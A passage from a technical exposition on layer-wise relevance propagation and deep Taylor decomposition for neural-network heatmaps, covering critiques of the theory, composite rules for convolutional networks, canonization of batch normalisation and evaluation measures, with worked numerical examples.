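The training-free method's conservation and positivity confirm that the program works, but they don't test the theory. The fractions in the rules are non-negative and add up to 1 whether or not $c_k$ is constant, so the method would pass both checks even if the approximation were poor. The comparison with the min-max model is a better test, because that model learns how the relevance depends on the inputs instead of assuming it. Montavon and colleagues take the similar heatmaps as a sign that the approximation holds in practice, but they judged the similarity by eye, on a network with only two layers. They also don't report the share of relevance that fell on the distractor, which would have been easy to calculate for this task.

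The preprint's supplement compares deep Taylor decomposition with LRP on the same networks and on two larger ones. LRP's αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well for one large network, but it gave overly sparse heatmaps for the other and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same across all the networks without any tuning, but the LRP heatmaps were sharper and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues concede that LRP was better in these respects and leave explaining why to future work.

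### Heatmaps for ImageNet photographs

The larger networks were CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Montavon and colleagues used them unchanged, with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule in all the others. This required some departures from the theory. Both networks contain normalisation layers, which the backward pass skips. They also have positive biases, which the derivation does not allow. Montavon and colleagues treat each such bias as an extra neuron by adding it to the rule's denominator. The bias then keeps a share of the relevance, so the pixels no longer receive the whole score.

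The preprint shows heatmaps for eight photographs. They highlight the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat, the flame above matchsticks and the wheels of a motorcycle. In a photograph of two frogs, both stand out, whereas sensitivity analysis favours one. The horizontal lines above the cat and the grass behind the motorcycle receive little relevance. The method does less well when the object is hard to separate from its surroundings. The heatmap of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour is diffuse, and in a photograph of a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance goes to the background.

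The two networks produced similar heatmaps, but GoogleNet's had finer detail. Montavon and colleagues connect this with its higher accuracy and suggest that CaffeNet depends more on context. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, because a first layer that moves across the image in larger steps leaves a coarser pattern regardless of what the network has learned. CaffeNet's first layer moves four pixels at a time and GoogleNet's moves two, and these steps are visible in the heatmaps when a section of a volcano's outline is enlarged.

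Montavon and colleagues did not support these observations with measurements. They used a handful of photographs from public image collections and compared the method on them only with sensitivity analysis, since searching for roots of whole networks of this size would have taken too long. They did not remove the highlighted pixels to see whether the score fell, and they refer readers to a separate study for a quantitative comparison of similar methods. They also show only one heatmap per network for each photograph, so readers cannot tell whether a cat's head highlighted for "cat" would also be highlighted for "dog". Later work found that heatmaps from the z⁺-rule hardly change with the class.

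## Whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules

Researchers have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP's heatmaps. A 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, for example, praises LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf quote this sentence, examine the theory, and conclude that the theory limits the choice of root points so little that it can justify almost any heatmap.

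Some of this freedom was already known. Montavon and colleagues call the root the one free variable of Taylor decomposition, and *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a workshop paper from 2016, uses the range of possible inputs to narrow the choice of root. Sixt and Landgraf add an analysis of how that choice affects the result when many expansions are applied in sequence.

### The recursion without the shortcut

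Sixt and Landgraf study the full procedure for which the training-free model is a shortcut. Let $a_i$ be the activations of one layer, and let $R_j(a)$ be the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer above, written as a function of those activations. Expanding each $R_j$ around its own root $\tilde a^{(j)}$ and adding up the terms gives the relevances of the lower layer:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{\tilde a^{(j)}}\,\big(a_i - \tilde a_i^{(j)}\big).$$

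These relevances depend on the activations one layer down, so the method repeats the same step until it reaches the pixels. Each expansion therefore requires differentiating the result of the one above it, including any root the user chose there.

The recursion does not determine a unique set of roots. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theoretic method for dividing a total among contributors. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, but no comparable set of axioms exists for deep Taylor decomposition.

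### Roots have to stay in the linear region

A single Taylor expansion of a whole network works poorly, partly because the root has to lie in the same linear region as the input, and that region is often tiny. Expanding one neuron at a time seemed to avoid this problem.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the recursion does not allow roots any farther from the input than before. Their proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the score, so both have the same linear regions. One layer down, the relevances contain the slopes of the layers above, so an expansion is valid only where those slopes stay constant. By induction, the permitted roots at each layer lie inside the linear region of the part of the network above that layer, and the recursion cannot enlarge this region.

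The result concerns the relevances of a whole layer, and the expansion for a single neuron can sometimes be exact even when its root lies outside the network's linear region. For example, suppose a network adds up two hidden neurons, $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ and $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2.8)$, and the input is (1, 2). The z⁺-rule puts the root of the first neuron at (0.5, 2), which is outside the network's linear region because the second neuron has switched off there. But the relevance of the first neuron is its own activation, which is linear all the way to this root, so the expansion is exact. Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any point on a neuron's active side in the one-layer case. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance also depends on its neighbours through the layers above, and a neighbour that switches off can make the expansion wrong.

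### Fixed roots lead back to the gradient

Suppose that the roots do not move when the activations change slightly. Subtracting a root then only shifts a relevance by a constant, and the derivative of a constant is zero. The slopes pass down through the network exactly as they do when a program computes an ordinary gradient. If all the neurons of the first hidden layer share one root $\tilde x$, the pixel relevances are

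$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i),$$

apart from a term for the relevance at $\tilde x$ itself. This is gradient × input with a movable reference point. The equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input in networks without biases is the special case in which every root is zero.

In the small network from the section on LRP, the user's choice of hidden root does not affect the input relevances. At the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$, and the score is $4h_1 - h_2 = 1$. With a hidden root at (0, 0), the hidden relevances are 4 and −3. With a hidden root at (0.5, 2), where the score is also zero, they are 2 and −1. In both cases, the hidden relevances have slopes (8, −2) and (−1, −1) with respect to the inputs, which add up to the score's gradient, (7, −3). An input root at zero then gives input relevances of 7 and −6.

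Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots legitimate and even attractive, because a program would need to search for a root only once in each linear region. But the heatmap can still jump where the input crosses into another region. Montavon and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition partly to get a method more stable than the gradient, and with fixed roots it is no more stable.

### Moving roots can produce any heatmap

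The roots behind the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule do move with the input. In that case, the derivative of the root enters the next expansion. For a single activation $a$ with slope $s$ and root $\tilde a(a)$, the relevance is $s\,(a - \tilde a(a))$, and its derivative is

$$s\,\big(1 - \tilde a'(a)\big).$$

The root's position at the actual activation determines the relevance in the current layer. The root's derivative $\tilde a'$ affects only the layers below, and the theory does not constrain it. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a user can obtain any explanation by choosing how the root changes with the activation.

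A calculation on the small network makes this concrete. Let the hidden root depend on $h_1$ as follows:

$$\tilde h_1 = 0.5 + p\,(h_1 - 1),\qquad \tilde h_2 = 4\tilde h_1.$$

The score is zero at this point for every $p$ and $h_1$, so the point is always a root. At the actual activations the root is (0.5, 2) regardless of $p$, so the hidden relevances are always 2 and −1. The value of $p$ only affects how far the root would move if $h_1$ changed. For the last step, we place each hidden neuron's input root on the line through the origin and the input (1, 2), which gives the following relevances.

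| p | Relevance of hidden neuron 1 | Relevance of hidden neuron 2 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4h₁ − 2 | 2 − h₂ | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2h₁ | 2h₁ − h₂ | 7 | −6 |
| 1.25 | 3 − h₁ | 5h₁ − h₂ − 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 − 4h₁ | 8h₁ − h₂ − 6 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the relevances sum to the score of 1. Every expansion is exact, and every root lies in the linear region of the input or on its edge. Yet with $p = 1.25$, the second input appears to be evidence for the class and the first evidence against it, although setting the second input to zero would raise the score from 1 to 7. The row for $p = 0$ has a fixed hidden root but still differs from gradient × input, because the two hidden neurons have different input roots.

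Hardly anyone would choose the root with $p = 1.25$, but the reasons for rejecting it would come from outside the theory, for example from checking how the score changes when an input changes.

### Biases and smooth activation functions

Zero or negative biases do not guarantee that the all-zero input is a valid root, although Montavon and colleagues require them mainly for that purpose. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. The output and its gradient are both zero at the origin, but the gradient is nonzero at an input with a positive score. The origin is therefore in a different linear region from that input and is not a valid root for it.

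For example, the neuron $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1). Its slope at the origin is zero, so an expansion there assigns no relevance to either input. Using the slope from the active side instead gives each input a relevance of 1, so the total is 2 rather than 1. The z⁺-rule comes from a search along a line, which avoids both errors because it stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the neuron switches off. The counterexample therefore rules out the origin as a general root but leaves the rule's derivation for a single neuron intact.

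Linear regions would no longer matter if the activation function had no corner. One such function is softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth curve that closely follows the ReLU when $z$ is far from zero. The expansion could then start from any point, though a distant root might require many higher-order terms. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursion also raises the order of the derivatives. The relevances of one layer contain a derivative of the relevances above, so the next expansion contains a second derivative, and a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. These higher derivatives are zero within a linear region of a ReLU network, but it is unclear how they behave for smooth activation functions.

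### The root-point experiment

These propositions concern the exact recursion, but programs use the training-free model, which never computes a root. To find out where its roots would lie, Sixt and Landgraf wrote a version that calculates them explicitly. They applied it to an untrained network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons each. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative. The relevances from their version matched those of the Captum library to within 0.00000001.

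One test compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input, using 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output exceeded 0.1. The two gradients must be equal if the points share a linear region. The theory requires this for every root, but none of the four rules tested (LRP-0, the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and LRP-γ with γ = 1) met the requirement. For LRP-γ, 38.70 percent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. In 13.85 percent of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so comparing the two points could not explain the output.

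An untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, because rules that always produced valid roots would do so for random weights too. Sixt and Landgraf say that this disproof was their only aim. The percentages do not show how often the roots are invalid in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks, which can have far more linear regions, to do worse, but they did not measure this.

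The check also does not measure how inaccurate the expansions are, because a root fails whether the gradient there differs slightly or points the opposite way. Some failures may be harmless, as with the root at (0.5, 2) above. Equal gradients also do not prove that two points share a region, because a path between them might cross a region with a different gradient.

A further doubt is that the pseudocode published with the experiment does not match the text of the paper. In the text, a root lies where the neuron's activation reaches zero, so the length of the step towards it depends on the activation. The pseudocode uses the neuron's relevance instead, and the two usually differ below the top layer. In the small network under LRP-γ with γ = 1, the first hidden neuron has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 1.6. The formula in the text puts its root at (0.33, 1.33), while the pseudocode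 puts it at (−0.07, 0.93), well beyond the point where the activation reaches zero. If a neuron's relevance is zero, the pseudocode takes no step, so the supposed root is the input itself, which passes the gradient check and leaves the output unchanged. The agreement with Captum does not resolve this doubt, because both versions give the same relevances.

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, its percentages cover other points as well as the roots of deep Taylor decomposition. The underlying objection does not depend on these percentages. Sixt and Landgraf point out that nothing in the training-free model keeps a root in the right region, and the two-neuron example already contains a root outside it.

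### What the training-free approximation leaves out

The best defence of deep Taylor decomposition is that Montavon and colleagues offered the training-free model as an approximation. The model assumes that a neuron's relevance is $R_k = c_k a_k$ with a constant $c_k$, so the next expansion uses the slope $c_k w_{ik}$ and drops the derivative of the root. An ordinary LRP program therefore never performs the calculation with different values of $p$. The user can choose only the search direction. Different directions still produce different heatmaps, but they cannot produce arbitrary ones through hidden derivatives.

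Under this defence, the Taylor expansion is no longer exact, so the defence depends on how accurate the approximation is. Sixt and Landgraf note that $c_k$ cannot be constant for all inputs. It could be approximately constant near one input if the root stays in the same linear region.

The approximation can fail even for small changes. Suppose an upper neuron computes $\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3)$, all three activations are 1, and the neuron's relevance equals its output of 1. The z⁺-rule gives the first two neurons a relevance of 0.5 each and the third a relevance of 0, so $c_1 = 0.5$. If $a_3$ rises to 1.5, the output falls to 0.5 and the first neuron's relevance falls to 0.25, but the model with a constant $c_1$ still predicts 0.5.

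Here $c_k$ changes because the relevance of the upper neuron changes, while the denominator $a_1 + a_2$ stays the same. Montavon and colleagues' argument that $c_k$ varies little because its denominators sum many activations therefore does not cover this case. The relevance of the first neuron depends on the inhibiting neuron, and an exact expansion would pass this dependence on to the inhibiting neuron's inputs, but the z⁺-rule does not. In deeper networks, then, the derivation assumes that inhibition can be left out and gives no independent reason for doing so.

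Another defence is that a rule can be judged by its results. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP before deep Taylor decomposition existed, so a gap in the later derivation does not refute the rules. The 2019 overview of LRP takes a similarly practical approach, advising users to look at the properties of each layer and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. Sixt and Landgraf find such criteria vague. They also consider empirical evaluation hard, because nobody knows in advance what the network relies on, and a strange heatmap may come from a fault in the method or from strange behaviour in the network. They see no way to repair the theory and recommend using several explanation methods and several measures of quality.

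Researchers had doubts about the z⁺-rule's results before 2022. Gu, Yang and Tresp examined the heatmaps and their foundation in deep Taylor decomposition, concluded that LRP does not distinguish between classes, and proposed a contrastive version. Sixt and Landgraf link this behaviour to the theory, which permits the roots that lead to the z⁺-rule and cannot exclude them. They also found the behaviour in a network that answers questions about images.

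Despite their criticism, the 2025 work on sensor fusion and distance-based classifiers still builds on the framework. For a single ReLU neuron, the framework remains informative because it specifies exactly which comparison a rule makes. For a deep network, it is better treated as a way to propose rules, which then need testing.

### Learning the roots from data

PatternAttribution learns the root from data instead of leaving the choice to the user. It uses the covariances between a neuron's inputs and its output as the search direction. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the method was motivated by the fact that the rules of deep Taylor decomposition respond poorly to noise in the input.

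Suppose one input contains a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and another only the noise, $x_2 = d$. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 recovers the signal, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. If signal and noise are independent, the output is correlated with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so the search direction is (1, 0). For $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the input is (3, 2) and the root is (2, 2), which has the same noise but no signal. The two points differ only in $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives all the relevance. LRP-0 would give relevances of 3 and −2, which depend on the noise.

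Unlike the roots of the other rules, this root has a clear meaning. It rests on the assumption that whatever varies with a neuron's output is the signal the neuron detects. Covariance captures only linear relationships and depends on the dataset, so estimating the root from other images could give a different result. The root also still changes with the input, so the exact recursion would again contain the root's derivative.

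A method can have a well-motivated root and still produce heatmaps that don't reflect the whole network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) tested a range of methods that pass modified signals backwards. For some of them, including PatternAttribution, the heatmaps did not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

### Relevance as a flow with minimal entropy

A more recent derivation does not use Taylor expansions. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) treat relevance as a flow through the network. Optimal transport moves a quantity from one distribution to another in the way that minimizes a chosen measure. In its entropic form, that measure is how far the movement departs from a given reference. Gibaru and Nyiri impose conservation by requiring every neuron to pass on exactly the relevance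 it receives, and then look for the flow closest to a reference taken from the forward pass.

For the z⁺-rule, the reference at a neuron consists of the fractions $q_j$ that its inputs supplied of the total positive contribution. If $p_j$ is the fraction of the neuron's relevance that goes to input $j$, the distance between the two is the relative entropy

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

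The relative entropy is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. The second hidden neuron of the small network received contributions of 1 and 2, so its reference is (1/3, 2/3). An equal split would have a relative entropy of about 0.06, while the z⁺-rule's split has a relative entropy of zero because it matches the reference. Once the reference is given, the z⁺-rule is therefore the unique solution.

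The derivation includes LRP-0 and the αβ-rule, but LRP-0 needs an extended definition of entropy because its fractions can be negative and so cannot always be probabilities. For example, the first hidden neuron has contributions of 2 and −1, which total 1, so the fractions are 2 and −1.

This framework has no roots, so the objections about linear regions and root derivatives do not apply. It also covers networks whose output jumps, such as those that send each input to one of several specialised subnetworks. But the minimum is always zero, so the solution copies the fractions in the reference. Choosing a rule therefore becomes choosing a reference, as Gibaru and Nyiri themselves describe it. Sarpong and Commey list both the conservation rule and the reference point among the five choices that researchers should report.

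One of the new rules in the paper shows how much the reference matters. It divides each neuron's relevance between exciting and inhibiting inputs according to the ratio of the neuron's activation to the largest activation in its layer. The first hidden neuron of the small network has an activation of 1, and the largest in its layer is 3, so it would send a third of its relevance to the input that excites it and two thirds to the input that inhibits it. This rule satisfies the same principle as the z⁺-rule, which sends everything to the exciting input. The result also depends on how entropy is measured. Measuring it over the whole flow through the network, connection by connection, instead of over the fractions at each neuron gives a different method, which the paper calls Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation.

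Gibaru and Nyiri use experiments to distinguish the rules. On the image network VGG-16, random changes to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001 altered the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5 percent and the other rules' heatmaps by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. This agrees with their proof that LRP-0 is discontinuous at the corner of a ReLU, where the z⁺-rule is continuous. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network whose hidden values can be negative, the rule based on activity had the highest faithfulness score of those they tested, while the z⁺-rule lost part of the output.

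## Combining rules in convolutional networks

Using a single propagation rule in every layer of a deep convolutional network usually gives a poor heatmap. LRP-0 produces gradient × input, which looks like noise in a deep network. The z⁺-rule produces a smooth map, but one that barely changes with the class being explained. Practitioners therefore use composites, which assign different rules to different layers.

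The noise comes from the erratic gradients of deep ReLU networks, an effect known as gradient shattering. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-0 and LRP-ε work well throughout shallower networks. The αβ-rule is robust to gradient shattering, but its best setting depends on the network. Montavon and colleagues found α = 1 and β = 0 more stable on GoogleNet, which is deeper than CaffeNet.

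In the small network from the section on LRP, a composite can apply LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺-rule in the lower layer. LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons relevances of 4 and −3. The z⁺-rule then assigns all of the first neuron's 4 to $x_1$, the only input that excites it, and divides the second neuron's −3 into −1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The inputs receive 3 and −2 in total, compared with 7 and −6 under LRP-0 alone and 1 and 0 under the z⁺-rule alone. The composite still shows that $x_2$ excites a neuron that counts against the class, but not that $x_2$ also inhibits the neuron that counts for it.

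### From the output to the pixels of VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with max-pooling after each block, followed by three fully connected layers. A typical composite for such a network looks like this.

| Part of the network | Rule | Noise | Spread | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a tiny ε | little, since there are only three layers | selects the high-level features that matter for the class | keeps evidence for and against |
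| Upper convolutions | LRP-ε | reduced | fewer, stronger features | keeps evidence for and against |
| Lower convolutions | LRP-γ or αβ-rule | strongly reduced | fuller coverage of the object | mostly follows the relevance from above |
| Pixel layer | zᴮ-rule or flat rule | little | fine with zᴮ, coarser with flat | follows the relevance from above |

Negative weights matter most near the output, because a neuron there may count for one class and against another. LRP-0 preserves this distinction, and users generally use it for these layers, as *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes.

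The αβ-rule can also give relevance the wrong sign at the output, because it assumes positive activations and a logit can be negative. If the logit for "church" is −2, the z⁺-rule divides −2 among the neurons that raised the logit. Evidence for the class then appears as evidence against it, and the error carries through to every pixel.

Cancellation between positive and negative contributions can build up over many more layers in the convolutions, so composites switch to LRP-ε there and then to LRP-γ or the αβ-rule. The resulting maps are smoother but hide some inhibition in the lower layers.

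The flat rule is an alternative to the zᴮ-rule for the layer that takes pixels as input. It divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring weights and pixel values. Adding a constant to every pixel therefore cannot change the result if the biases are adjusted to compensate. The rule is not useful in a fully connected layer, because every input would receive the same relevance.

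Users can control how detailed the heatmap is by extending the flat rule to higher layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. With no flat rule, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. With the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers, it shows only the general region of the cat, because all the detail comes from the 7 by 7 grid that enters the fully connected layers. The heatmap still depends on the class because LRP-0 or LRP-ε has already determined which cells of that grid matter.

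Composites differ in which rules they apply to which layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which looks for networks that rely on accidental features of their training data, uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and the zᴮ-rule near the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a version that uses the αβ-rule in all convolutional layers except those nearest the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) applies this version in geoscience, with and without the flat rule in the lowest layers.

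The original training-free model of deep Taylor decomposition assumes the z⁺-rule in the layer above, so composites do not fit it. LRP's developers extended the model to LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. Under these rules too, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that they assume is roughly constant. For LRP-0 the factor is the gradient, which is constant within a linear region. LRP-0 near the output therefore fits the assumption better than the z⁺-rule does, but only for changes small enough to stay in that region.

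### Measuring how well composites locate objects

Composites spread through the literature because their heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure the improvement. They used photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object, and calculated the share of positive relevance inside the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}},\qquad \mu_w = \mu\cdot\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

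Here $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. The weighted version, $\mu_w$, gives small objects more influence. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60 percent of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 2.4. If relevance were spread evenly over the image, $\mu$ would be 0.25 and $\mu_w$ would be 1.

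This measure only makes sense if the network bases its decision on the object. To check whether it does, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours. Covering the object reduced the score for its class more than covering the surroundings did, especially when the object was small. This supports the assumption on average, but individual decisions may still depend on the background.

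| | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | CaffeNet |
| Images | 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Labelled classes per image | one | one or more |
| Heatmaps measured per method | one per image | about 15,000 in total |
| Network's performance | correct class among the top five for 90.1 percent of images | mean average precision of 72.12 |

They compared composites with LRP-0 and the αβ-rule, each applied to every layer, and with Guided Backprop, a modified gradient method. For VGG-16, they also included PatternAttribution. They concluded that composites locate objects and distinguish classes better than a single rule does. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, every method that used a single rule highlighted much the same areas for both animals.

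PASCAL VOC is the harder test of whether a heatmap depends on the class, because one photograph can contain several labelled objects. If a method highlights both a cat and a dog when explaining either class, some of the relevance falls outside the bounding box for that class, which lowers the score. On a photograph of a single object, the same method can score well even though its heatmap doesn't depend on the class.

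### Max-pooling and residual connections

A convolutional network also contains steps that are not weighted sums followed by a ReLU, and a composite needs a rule for each of them. For max-pooling, the options are the winner-take-all and proportional rules from the section on deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon replaces max-pooling with average pooling in the backward pass, which under LRP-0 is equivalent to the proportional rule because all the pooling weights are equal. In a window with activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the neurons receive 50, 37.5, 12.5 and 0 percent of the relevance. The flat rule would give each neuron 25 percent, including the inactive one.

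Residual connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, so information can bypass the group. ResNets, a widely used family of image networks, consist mainly of such groups. The addition is a linear layer with weights of 1. If the bypass contributes 3 and the layers contribute 1, LRP-0 gives three quarters of the relevance to the bypass and one quarter to the layers. If the layers contribute −2 instead, the sum is 1, and LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 3 for the bypass and by −2 for the layers. The z⁺-rule would give all the relevance to the bypass here.

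Programmers often write the addition as a plus sign rather than a separate layer, so software that replaces the backward pass layer by layer misses it. The ordinary gradient of a sum then passes the full relevance to both branches, which doubles the total. ResNet-18 has eight such additions, so if the other layers conserve relevance, the pixel relevances would sum to 2⁸ = 256 times the score.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) make the additions explicit before they run LRP. They also cover EfficientNet, whose gates multiply some of its signals by a factor computed from the image. They assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

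### One function, two heatmaps

Batch normalisation is a step that stabilises training by rescaling the output of a layer. In a trained network it performs the same calculation for every image. It subtracts a stored mean $m$ from its input $u$, divides by the square root of a stored variance $v$ (plus a small constant $\delta$), multiplies by a learned scale $s$ and adds a learned offset $t$:

$$\mathrm{BN}(u) = g\,(u - m) + t,\qquad g = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}.$$

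Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different layers, and their heatmaps can differ. For example, one network has the neuron $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$, with the input (1, 2) and a relevance of 1. In the other, a convolution computes $u = -2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and batch normalisation with $g = -1$ and $m = t = 0$ reverses the sign before the ReLU.

| Rule | One layer: relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Convolution and batch normalisation: relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
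|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 1.6, −0.8 | 1.28, −0.64 |
| z⁺-rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

LRP-0 gives the same result for both networks because it equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function. LRP-ε loses a fifth of the relevance once in the first network and twice in the second. In the second network, the z⁺-rule reverses the explanation. It passes all the relevance to $u$ and then to $x_2$, the input that raised $u$. Raising $u$ lowers the neuron's output, so all the relevance goes to the input that inhibited the neuron. LRP-γ with γ = 1 fails in the second network because the contributions to $u$ become −2 and 2, which makes the denominator zero.

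The remedy is to merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer before computing the heatmap. If that layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the merged layer has

$$w' = g\,w,\qquad b' = g\,(b - m) + t.$$

In the example, $w'$ is (2, −0.5) and $b'$ is zero, which gives the first network. Researchers call this rewriting canonization. It leaves the network's output unchanged, and the z⁺-rule then assigns relevance to each input based on its effect on the value that enters the ReLU.

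The formula works for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, where batch normalisation follows a convolution. If batch normalisation comes before a convolution, one can merge it into that convolution instead. However, convolutions usually pad the edges of the image with zeros, which the original network adds after normalisation. The merged layer would normalise these zeros too, so its bias would need to vary with position to correct for this.

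DenseNets are harder because each block feeds all later ones, and a ReLU separates batch normalisation from the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues put the ReLU before the normalisation. Their modified ReLU replaces every value that normalisation would make negative with the value that normalisation maps to zero. This keeps the result the same and lets them merge the normalisation into the convolution.

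Merging linear layers removes only the differences that come from splitting one linear step into several. The section on deep Taylor decomposition describes two networks that compute the larger of two inputs. These networks differ in their ReLUs, so the z⁺-rule still gives them different heatmaps after merging.

### What canonization changes in real networks

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on four networks, using up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for a composite that uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers. The faithfulness score comes from a deletion test that blurs regions in order of relevance. The last column shows how similar the heatmap is to that of another class chosen at random, with values near 1 meaning that the two are almost identical.

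| Network | Faithfulness, before and after | Share of relevance in the box, before and after | Similarity to another class's heatmap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.48 |

Canonization increased the share of relevance in the box for all four networks. Its effect on faithfulness was small except for DenseNet, where many of the original heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels and did not reflect the network's behaviour. The benefit also depended on the rule. With a composite based on α = 2 and β = 1, canonization lowered EfficientNet's faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues conclude that these settings suit EfficientNet poorly.

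The same measurements show that the rule in the upper layers affects how well heatmaps distinguish between classes. Using the z⁺-rule throughout the merged VGG-16 placed 70 percent of the relevance in the box, compared with 71 percent for the composite. But its heatmaps for two classes had a similarity of 1.00, compared with 0.54 for the composite. Localisation on photographs with one labelled object therefore cannot detect insensitivity to class, the main fault that composites are meant to correct. Similarity between classes can also mislead, because heatmaps that concentrate on the same object will resemble each other. Pahde and colleagues give this as the reason similarity often rose after canonization.

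### Choosing rules by a stated measure

Critics can object that a user can try different rules until the heatmap looks right. A heatmap chosen because it highlights the object is poor evidence that the network relies on the object. If the network relied on the background instead, choosing rules this way would hide the problem. Theory does little to prevent this, since Sixt and Landgraf found that deep Taylor decomposition does not restrict the choice of rules enough.

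Users could instead choose the rules by a measure they state in advance. Pahde and colleagues tested this approach with VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups and tried six values of γ in each, from 0 to 10, which gives 1,296 combinations. They tested each combination with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations.

No setting was best on every measure, so the user still has to decide which measure matters. The value of γ in the lowest convolutions largely determined how stable the heatmap was under small changes to the image, while the value in the fully connected layers had the most influence on whether the heatmap changed with the class. High values in the lowest convolutions made the heatmaps more faithful, better localised and more concise, which supports the usual practice of favouring positive contributions in those layers.

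Choosing rules by the wrong measure can favour heatmaps that barely depend on the class being explained. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) studies a network that answers questions about artificial scenes, so the objects needed for each answer are known. It compares single rules with combinations that use LRP-ε in the last three layers or in all fully connected layers. For a similar network, Pahde and colleagues followed the CLEVR-XAI work and used the zᴮ-rule at the pixels and the z⁺-rule everywhere else. After canonization, 83 percent of the relevance fell on the right objects for simple questions and 86 percent for complex ones (counting positive values and squaring them). Yet the heatmap for a random other answer was almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. This need not be a fault, because a question about one object directs attention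 to that object whatever the answer is. However, the heatmap does little to explain why the network preferred its answer.

Users can also choose a rule by testing the candidates on data with known answers before they look at real data. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does this for networks that classify graphs, such as maps of interacting proteins. It compares four rules on artificial graphs that contain a known signal. For three kinds of structured signal, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked a node that carried the signal first. They also placed about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on such nodes, more than the αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule did. The study uses LRP-ε for the rest of its analysis.

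This procedure is better than choosing by appearance, but it assumes that the real signal resembles the artificial one. When the signal was very sparse, all four rules placed only about 17 to 23 percent of the relevance on the true nodes. The classifier was also less accurate in that case, at about 80 percent compared with nearly 100, so the rules may not be the only cause of the low scores. The preference for LRP-ε conflicts with experience from deep image networks, which suggests that users should retest a composite before using it on a different kind of network.

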